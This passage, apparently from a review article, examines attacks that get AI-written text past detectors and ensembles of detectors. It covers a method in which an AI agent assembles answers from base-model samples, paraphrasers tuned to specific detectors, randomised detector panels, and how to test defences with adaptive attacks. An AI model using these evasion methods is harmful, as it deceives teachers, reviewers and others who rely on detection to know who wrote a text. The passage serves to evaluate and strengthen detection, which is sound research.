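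A few queries to a detector, without any tuning, seem to do little to help a model evade it. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, let Claude Opus 5 check its drafts with Pangram 4 up to 15 times per text. Pangram 4 labelled 75% of the resulting text as AI-written on average, compared with 77% when the model could not check.

### Attacks that never contact the detector

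Some attacks avoid both measures because they use no information from any detector. The main attack in Dhingra and Pruthi's study relies on base models, which are trained to continue ordinary text but not to act as assistants. Commercial detectors often miss their output. In the attack, Claude Opus 5 planned each response, sampled passages from a base model, and assembled most of the response from those passages and text the user had supplied.

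The average share of a response that Pangram 4 labelled as AI-written fell from 77% to 24%. Quality, averaged over tests of storytelling, factual grounding, instruction following and health advice, fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. But T is almost zero in this attack and u is high. The average cost per response rose from about 10 cents to $1.82 at list prices, and the cost for stories and health questions rose nearly 30-fold. Few people would mind paying $1.82 for one essay, but a million texts at that average would cost about $1.8 million.

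Adding members would not have changed this much. Pangram 4 labelled 19% of the assembled responses as AI-generated overall. An older version of Pangram labelled 3%, a detector called EditLens 6%, and Binoculars 1%. A panel that flagged a response when any of the four did would catch at most 29%, at a higher FPR than Pangram 4 alone. (Pangram 4 also labelled 17% as mixed, which a strict defender might choose to count.)

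Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EASE*, report an attack that alters how a language model picks each next token, according to how uncertain the model is at that point. It needs no tuning and no detector, and it reduced detection across three language models with negligible extra computation. It does need the model's token probabilities. Dhingra and Pruthi note that the leading commercial services don't provide these, so an attacker would have to write with an open model.

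### Keeping the members secret

An attacker who doesn't know which detectors are in the ensemble can use public ones as a substitute. Secrecy then protects the ensemble only to the extent that attacks fail to transfer, and they often do transfer, as StealthRL did to Binoculars. David and Gervais tuned a paraphraser to one commercial detector, Winston, and it left a median AUROC of 0.58 across all the detectors they tested, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

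Gu and colleagues found that attacks tuned to trained classifiers also worked against Binoculars, a likelihood detector, but attacks tuned to Binoculars failed against the classifiers. If this holds generally, an attacker who can evade a good classifier can evade likelihood detectors with little extra effort, so a secret likelihood detector in the ensemble adds little to T.

A secret classifier is more useful, especially one trained on the kind of writing being checked. For example, a peer-review classifier still ranked texts accurately after DEPO had been tuned to another detector. But the defender also has to keep strangers from querying the classifier, or an attacker can use its outputs to build a copy without learning what the original is.

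### Drawing one member at random

A defender could also keep the whole panel public and pick one member at random for each text. If the defender picks member i with probability αᵢ, a rewrite y passes with probability

α₁z₁(y) + … + αₙzₙ(y)

where zᵢ(y) is 1 if y passes member i and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the faithful rewrite that makes this sum largest. Under an "any" rule, the chance is instead the product z₁(y) × … × zₙ(y), which is 1 only if y passes them all. The product is never larger than the sum, so at the same member thresholds the "any" rule always lets through the same number of texts or fewer.

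The random draw has a smaller false-positive problem, however, because its FPR is the weighted average of the members' FPRs. Each member can therefore run at the full 1% FPR instead of splitting it with the others. The draw also saves the defender money, since only one member runs on each text.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random draw beats the best member alone. They wrote about image classifiers, but their result assumes nothing about how the classifiers work. For two members, let η₁ and η₂ be the success rates of an attacker who adapts to each one separately. Let R be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either member but cannot fool both with the same change. The draw helps only if R is greater than the gap between η₁ and η₂. The best choice is then to pick each member half the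 time, which gives the attacker a success rate of

(η₁ + η₂ − R)/2

Suppose an attacker gets 90% of texts past one detector and 70% past the other. If R is 30%, a random draw between the detectors lets 65% through, slightly better than the stronger detector's 70%. If R is 10%, the draw lets 75% through, and the defender does better with the stronger detector alone. No value of R could bring the draw below 45%. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a large R is hard to achieve because attacks transfer between detectors, which also limits how much secrecy helps.

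An attacker can also resubmit the same text. If the defender picks a new member at random for each submission, a text that passes half the members has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Using the text's content to determine which member is picked would stop simple resubmission, but a trivial edit could then change the pick. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) treats it as essential that the pick not depend on the input, because the attacker must not be able to influence it.

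### Meaning as a cost

Shorter passing regions and stricter thresholds should push attackers towards rewrites that stray further from the original. Lost meaning may therefore be the drawback of evasion that a good ensemble increases most, and it is also the hardest to measure. In an audit published in November 2026, Wang, Zhu and Chen examined one part of it, whether specific details survive rewriting.

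A program compared the 33 machine-written texts from the public leaderboard's October 2026 round with the 363 rewrites that the leaderboard's 11 commercial tools had made of them. It extracted every number, date, name of a person or organisation, and quoted passage of at least three words from each source text, and checked whether each was still in the rewrite. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one such detail. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

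The tools altered quoted passages most, and none kept more than 4 of the 15 word for word. But nine of the 15 were things like sample phrases and rhetorical questions, which a writer can reword without making anything false, so this count overstates the harm. The tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the documents that had any, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth. The ranking of the tools means little with so few documents per tool, but results on an earlier month's texts were similar overall (19% to 50%, counting quotations).

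Errors in the program don't seem large enough to change this. Two AI systems checked samples of its work, but no person did. They judged 84% to 100% of its flagged changes to be real and estimated that it found 93% to 95% of all changes. The program also misses a change when the original detail appears elsewhere in the text. One tool turned advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, and the program counted the number as kept because there was a 2 elsewhere in the text.

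The audit does not establish a trade-off between evading detectors and keeping facts. Tools that kept more details tended to evade detectors less, with a correlation of −0.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, which includes zero. The tool that evaded detectors best altered details in 65% of documents, the joint highest share, but the one that evaded them least still altered details in 55%.

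An open rewriting model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in US government prose. This is weak evidence that a text can evade detection without losing much meaning, because the rewriting didn't help the drafts get past the detectors. On average across four detectors, at a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, about 78% of the drafts passed before rewriting and about 74% passed afterwards.

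### How far to trust similarity scores

Most attack studies use an automatic similarity score to measure how well meaning is preserved, and such scores tend to miss the kind of errors the audit counted. StealthRL's rewrites showed that they can also miss larger losses of content.

In Gu and colleagues' tests, rewrites by DIPPER, the 2023 paraphraser, had an average BERTScore of about 0.9, which would meet DEPO's minimum of 0.85. Dhingra and Pruthi ran DIPPER on answers that had to rely entirely on a supplied document. The share of answers that were acceptable and fully supported by the document fell from 82% before paraphrasing to under 2% afterwards. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different texts and a single unsupported sentence is enough to fail an answer. But they show that a rewrite can score 0.9 and still be useless for its purpose.

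Language models can also be flawed judges of writing. Dhingra and Pruthi replaced the judges from an earlier study because those judges gave nearly perfect marks to everything a current model wrote. Even with a newer judge, some ratings favoured rough or fragmented prose over well-constructed text.

Similarity scores are enough to identify a rewrite that changes the subject or omits most of the original's content, but not to establish that two rewrites are equally faithful, which a comparison between an ensemble and its best member requires. That takes at least a check that specific details and logical connections are preserved, and probably some human readers.

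### What an ordinary user pays

Commercial rewriting tools can work very well, as the test on Pangram and GPTZero showed. The company selling the tool has already paid T and spreads it over its customers, so a student pays only a fee and needs no technical knowledge. An ensemble that raises T therefore barely affects the student, as long as the company thinks the larger set of detectors is worth tuning to.

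Evasion still lowers the quality of the user's text. The service that Karr and colleagues tested made abstracts 27% longer on average, from 180 words to 229, and reduced the share of academic vocabulary. Anyone who submits the result also has to check it against the original, because errors were common enough in the audit to make this necessary. For a short text, careful checking may take about as long as rewriting it by hand. The user also usually can't tell which detectors the reader runs.

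### An ensemble against its best member

Nobody seems to have compared the effort needed to evade an ensemble with the effort needed to evade its best member when meaning is preserved equally well. Meng and colleagues came closest. They averaged the scores of up to three detectors built on different language models, queried the average, trained a copy on the results, and tuned their paraphraser to the copy. On a collection of ChatGPT answers, using three detectors halved the share of texts that passed. They considered this a weak defence and suggested that models trained on the same data share weaknesses.

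Halving the attacker's success would be a substantial gain if it held up. But the attacker relied on a single RoBERTa copy of the target, which may imitate an average of three different models less well than it imitates one. The drop could therefore come from a worse copy and disappear with more queries or a better copy. Meng and colleagues also compared only success rates. They didn't measure how much more effort the attacker would need, or how much of the text's meaning would be lost, to get back to the original rate.

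## How to test an ensemble against an attacker who knows it

Researchers working on image classifiers have long had to ask whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or just because the attack was weak. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, the team broke all thirteen defences they examined, using methods that were already well known.

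### What the original tests got wrong

Three of the thirteen defences were ensembles. One trained several networks together and rewarded them for differing in how they ranked the wrong answers, so that a single altered image would be less likely to mislead them all. Its designers reported that it still classified 48% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time.

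| Change to the attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original test: ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different method, starting from a heavily altered image | 5% |
| Several attempts with that method | 0% |

The original attack stopped too early because its ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, could reach the limit only if they all pointed the same way. The designers had tried many attacks, but several were nearly identical and fell short for the same reason. Their results also contained a warning sign, because with twice the permitted change the ensemble appeared to beat a leading classifier trained directly on attacks, by 30.4% to 27.8%. Tramèr and colleagues thought this unlikely.

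In another ensemble, each network learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and the ensemble picked the class that best fitted all their answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack, and nearly 40% even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same flat grey, leaving any classifier to guess, so the attack must have been failing. A chain of numerically unstable calculations had ruined the gradients it relied on. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed those calculations and repeatedly tried to push images into each wrong class, accuracy fell below 5%.

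The last ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that store numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three outputs, knowing that it doesn't match a majority vote, in which two networks can outvote a third however confident it is. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%. A mismatched attack can therefore break an ensemble, but the tester learns very little if it fails.

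In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in defences for language models. Their attacks got past 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defences.

### Fixing the thresholds first

Before testing a text ensemble, the tester should fix any input cleaning, the members, the combining rule and the thresholds, as the defender would in real use. The tester should set the thresholds on one set of human texts and measure the FPR of the final verdict on a separate set, because thresholds fit the quirks of the texts used to choose them.

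After that, the thresholds must stay fixed. A tester who adjusts them after seeing the rewritten texts gives the defender information that no real defender has. MGTEVAL, the evaluation platform from Li, Zhou and colleagues, correctly uses the same threshold for unaltered and attacked text. But the test split in its demonstration has about 100 human texts, which is too few for the strictest figure it reports, because an FPR of 0.1% amounts to a tenth of a text.

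Ranganath and Ramesh set StealthRL's thresholds on the same 15,310 human texts they used for evaluation. This does little harm with so many texts, since the true false positive rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Li and colleagues' evaluation of FIBER has a bigger problem. For the collection of texts from older models, they used the labelled test texts to choose the thresholds for both FIBER and Binoculars.

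### Matching the attack to the rule

The attacker's objective should fall below its threshold exactly when the text passes. For an "any" rule, that objective is the largest margin (a member's score minus its threshold). For an average it is the weighted sum, and for a trained combiner such as FIBER it is the combiner's own output. If some edits improve the objective without moving the ensemble closer to a "human" verdict, the attack may use its whole budget on them.

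The tester should use the members' raw scores even if the ensemble reports only a verdict. Most small edits leave every vote unchanged, so the tester can't tell from the votes alone which edits help. Attackers who see only verdicts can easily build a copy of the ensemble, so a test that hides the scores would mostly measure how good the tester's copy was.

Multiplying one member's margin by a constant doesn't change whether a text passes, but it can change which member the search works on. Trying more than one scaling is therefore worthwhile before concluding that an ensemble resists evasion.

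### Checking that the attack is strong enough

The tester should keep raising the attacker's budget (more candidates per text, or more rounds of tuning) until the success rate levels off. Two versions of one text attack suggest how much the budget can matter. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* uses a detector to choose among candidates at every token. Ranganath and Ramesh, who included the attack as a baseline, used a detector to choose among four finished paraphrases. Both versions used a version of OpenAI's classifier for this, but the MAGE detector still caught 67% of the texts after the four-candidate version and only 14% after the token-by-token one. The two teams used different samples and similarity requirements, which explains some of the gap, but a defender who had run only the weaker version would have thought MAGE fairly robust.

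Even a success rate that has levelled off may belong to a poor attack, but several checks can expose one.

If the tester drops the requirement to preserve meaning, nearly every text should pass, because the attacker could submit human writing, which would pass 99% of the time at 1% FPR. Wang, Shen and colleagues ran a version of DEPO without its limit on lost meaning, and 99.5% of its texts passed the MAGE detector. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same logic to a defence for speech recognition. They concluded that its designers' attack contained a mistake because it sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion.

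The attack should also be able to evade each member of the ensemble on its own. For example, the RADAR-tuned version of DEPO got 96% of RAID texts past RADAR at 1% FPR. If a tester's attack can't evade RADAR alone, its failure against an ensemble containing RADAR comes from a weakness in the attack.

Under an "any" rule, every text that passes the ensemble also passes each member, so the joint attack can't succeed more often than the best possible attack on any one member at the same threshold. If it does in a test, the attack used on that member was too weak. This probably happened when He and colleagues fooled feature squeezing on photographs with less distortion than one of its parts seemed to require. The joint attack also shouldn't do worse than a transfer attack, because the joint attacker could have submitted the transferred texts. The upper limit does not hold for an average, which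 can be easier to evade than its best member.

### Counting successes and false alarms

A rewrite should count as a success only if it both passes the ensemble and says what the original said. Studies often report the two results separately, but if 60% of rewrites pass and 60% are faithful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The true share is likely towards the lower end, because rewrites that change more tend to evade better. Testers should check faithfulness for each text, not on average, and use the same check for the ensemble and its individual detectors.

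The tester should also apply the same rewriting to human texts and count how many the ensemble flags at the unchanged thresholds. Otherwise a detector that reacts only to the rewriting will look robust. Shill and Nandi did this with a paraphraser on RAID texts, using thresholds that flag 1% of unaltered human writing. After paraphrasing, Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts, the RoBERTa classifier 7% and RADAR 3%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20%, depending on which language model it used. An "any" rule over Binoculars, RoBERTa and RADAR would therefore flag between 14% and 24% of paraphrased human texts, compared with at most 3% of unaltered ones.

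Some defenders may want those flags, since a model did rewrite the words. But they can't then present the ensemble as a test of who wrote the original, and people who use software to polish their own drafts need to know that their text may be flagged.

### Comparing with the best member

A tester comparing an ensemble with its best member should allow that member the ensemble's full false positive rate (FPR) and attack both with the same budget. The tester should choose the best member using texts that are not in the test set, as a defender would have to.

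FIBER's published figures show why detectors must be compared at the same FPR. On its main collection, FIBER caught 54% of machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 30%, but some of that gain comes from FIBER flagging more of everything. The reported precision implies that FIBER flagged about 30% of the human texts and Fast-DetectGPT about 13%. On the collection from older models, a single detector, Binoculars, did better than FIBER on both measures. It caught 82% of machine texts at an FPR of about 10%, by the same calculation, while FIBER caught 77% at about 11%.

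### An invented example

Suppose an ensemble flags a text when either detector A or detector B flags it. The defender has set each detector's FPR at 0.5%, so the ensemble's FPR is at most 1%. An attacker has three faithful rewrites of one text. The table gives each rewrite's margin on each detector, and a negative margin means the rewrite passes that detector.

| Rewrite | Margin on A | Margin on B | Average margin | Larger margin |
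|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.100 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.075 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.045 | −0.04 |

An attacker who tunes to A chooses rewrite 1, which B flags, and one who tunes to B chooses rewrite 2, which A flags. An attacker who tunes to the average also chooses rewrite 1, because its very low score on A outweighs its high score on B. Only an attacker who minimises the larger margin chooses rewrite 3, the only one that passes both detectors, although it is not the best of the three on either.

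Over 1,000 texts, the results might look like this.

| Attack | Passes A | Passes B | Passes the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A | 92% | 20% | 19% |
| Tuned to B | 35% | 78% | 31% |
| Tuned to the average | 88% | 45% | 41% |
| Tuned to the larger margin | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| The same, with four times as many candidates | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, with sixteen times as many | 77% | 76% | 74% |

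Suppose B is the better detector, and an attack tuned to B gets 75% of texts past B alone at a 1% FPR. A defender who tested the ensemble only with the attack tuned to A would report that the ensemble had cut the attacker's success from 75% to 19%. The matched attack, which is tuned to both detectors, still succeeds on 74% of texts when given enough candidate rewrites. The detectors did fail on different texts under the transfer attacks, but most texts had faithful rewrites that pass both detectors, and only the matched attack searched for them.

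### How the published studies score

The table scores the main studies against these requirements, covering both attacks on detectors and defences that combine or harden them. The only defence not described earlier, *MOSAIC* (2024), combines several language models into one detector, weighting them to predict the text as well as possible in the worst case. A dash means that a requirement doesn't apply or can't be judged from the published account.

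| Study | Attack matched to the combined verdict | Thresholds fixed on separate human texts | Attack strength checked | Meaning required | Human texts edited too | Best member at the same FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Paraphrasing* | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| StealthRL | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| DEPO | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, on average | No | No |
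| Shportko and Verbitsky | No | No | No | – | No | Partly |
| FIBER | No attack | No | – | – | – | Partly |
| Teja and colleagues | No | Partly | No | – | – | – |
| *MOSAIC* | No | – | No | – | No | – |

StealthRL partly meets the matching criterion because it tuned its paraphraser to a weighted average of two detectors but scored every detector separately. The attack studies partly meet the strength criterion because their attacks beat the detectors they were tuned to, but the studies did not report raising the attack budget until success levelled off.

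The gaps matter less for a successful attack than for a successful defence. A mismatched or under-resourced attack can only understate how badly an ensemble would do, so if it succeeds anyway, the result holds unless the thresholds were loose or the rewrites lost the original meaning. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* used a single guide and no knowledge of the other detectors, and its texts would still have defeated an "any" rule over six of them. That result holds, though there is some doubt about how many of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

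StealthRL's finding that it evades four detectors also holds up, but its rewrites did too poorly on entailment to be called meaning-preserving. DEPO has the most convincing results on meaning. It shows that attacks tuned separately to MAGE and RADAR evade each detector at 1% FPR, but not whether one faithful rewrite could evade both.

The defence studies do worse. Shportko and Verbitsky's ensemble kept a tiny lead over its best member under a fixed attack, but nobody knows whether the lead would remain at equal false positive rates. *MOSAIC* reports good resilience to RAID's ready-made attacks, except synonym swaps and invisible characters. That result holds for those attacks, but the test used untouched human texts and no attacker who knew about the ensemble. Li and colleagues do not claim that FIBER resists evasion.

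Teja and colleagues present their method as a promising path towards genuine robustness. Their comparison of fixed attacks doesn't cover an attacker who knows that their classifier measures how much a cleaning step changes a text. Such an attacker can run that step and keep only the rewrites it barely changes. Of the defence teams in this literature, Masrour and colleagues came closest to a full test, since they put human texts through the rewriting tools and tuned an attack to their own detector. But they tested a single detector, and nobody outside the team has repeated the attack.

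### ATHENA's many weak defences

A designer might object that these ensembles are too small. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) instead combines many weak image classifiers. Each one transforms the image, for instance by rotating, shifting or denoising it, and then classifies the result with a network trained on images transformed the same way. The paper used 22 of these classifiers for photographs and 72 for handwritten digits, and tested the ensembles at several levels of attacker knowledge.

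The ensembles did well against attackers who knew little. When the attacker tuned images to an undefended classifier, ATHENA usually made fewer errors than a classifier trained on attacks. Its worst small ensembles improved a lot with size, and under one attack the error rate fell from 50% to 26%. When the attacker trained a copy of the ensemble on its answers and tuned images to the copy, the share of images that transferred was about a quarter lower on average than in the same attack on an undefended classifier. Both are transfer attacks, like the ones tuned to A or B in the invented example.

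Meng, Su and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every member. Against a majority vote of the 22 members, their attack altered the image to fool one member after another, stopping once it had fooled enough of them or reached a limit on the total change. With the limit at 5% of the image's size, measured as the Euclidean norm of its pixel values, the attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of images. With a limit of 27.5%, it fooled the vote on 71.8%, and the average image misled 18 members.

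The attack's stopping rule matches a majority vote, but its search does not, because each step follows the gradient of a single member and the published procedure never checks whether a later change has undone an earlier success. The 71.8% is therefore a minimum, and the 7.4% is weak evidence of resistance even at the strict limit. A separate attack on the version of ATHENA that averages its members' outputs is better matched to its target, because it optimises an average over all the members the attacker knows. Its success grew as the attacker learned of more members. The team notes that an attacker could strengthen it by sampling more transformations, which would take a lot of computation, so its success had probably not levelled off.

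In ATHENA's favour, they point out that the strongest images looked heavily altered, so a person might notice. Such an image is like a rewritten text that no longer means the same thing, which is a fair reason to discount the 71.8%. They also added a program that detects altered images, and it caught about 90% of the attacks on digits. But the attacker hadn't tuned those images to the new program, so this is another transfer result.

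The other is the time an attack takes. The strongest attack took 34 seconds per photograph, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended classifier, and about ten minutes per digit against the 72-member version. As with text, the delay matters mainly to someone who has many images to alter. On these images, Meng, Su and colleagues found that the vote's error rate was mostly 10% to 20% lower than an undefended classifier's. They did not run the same attack against the strongest of the 22 members alone, so it is unknown whether the other 21 added any resistance.
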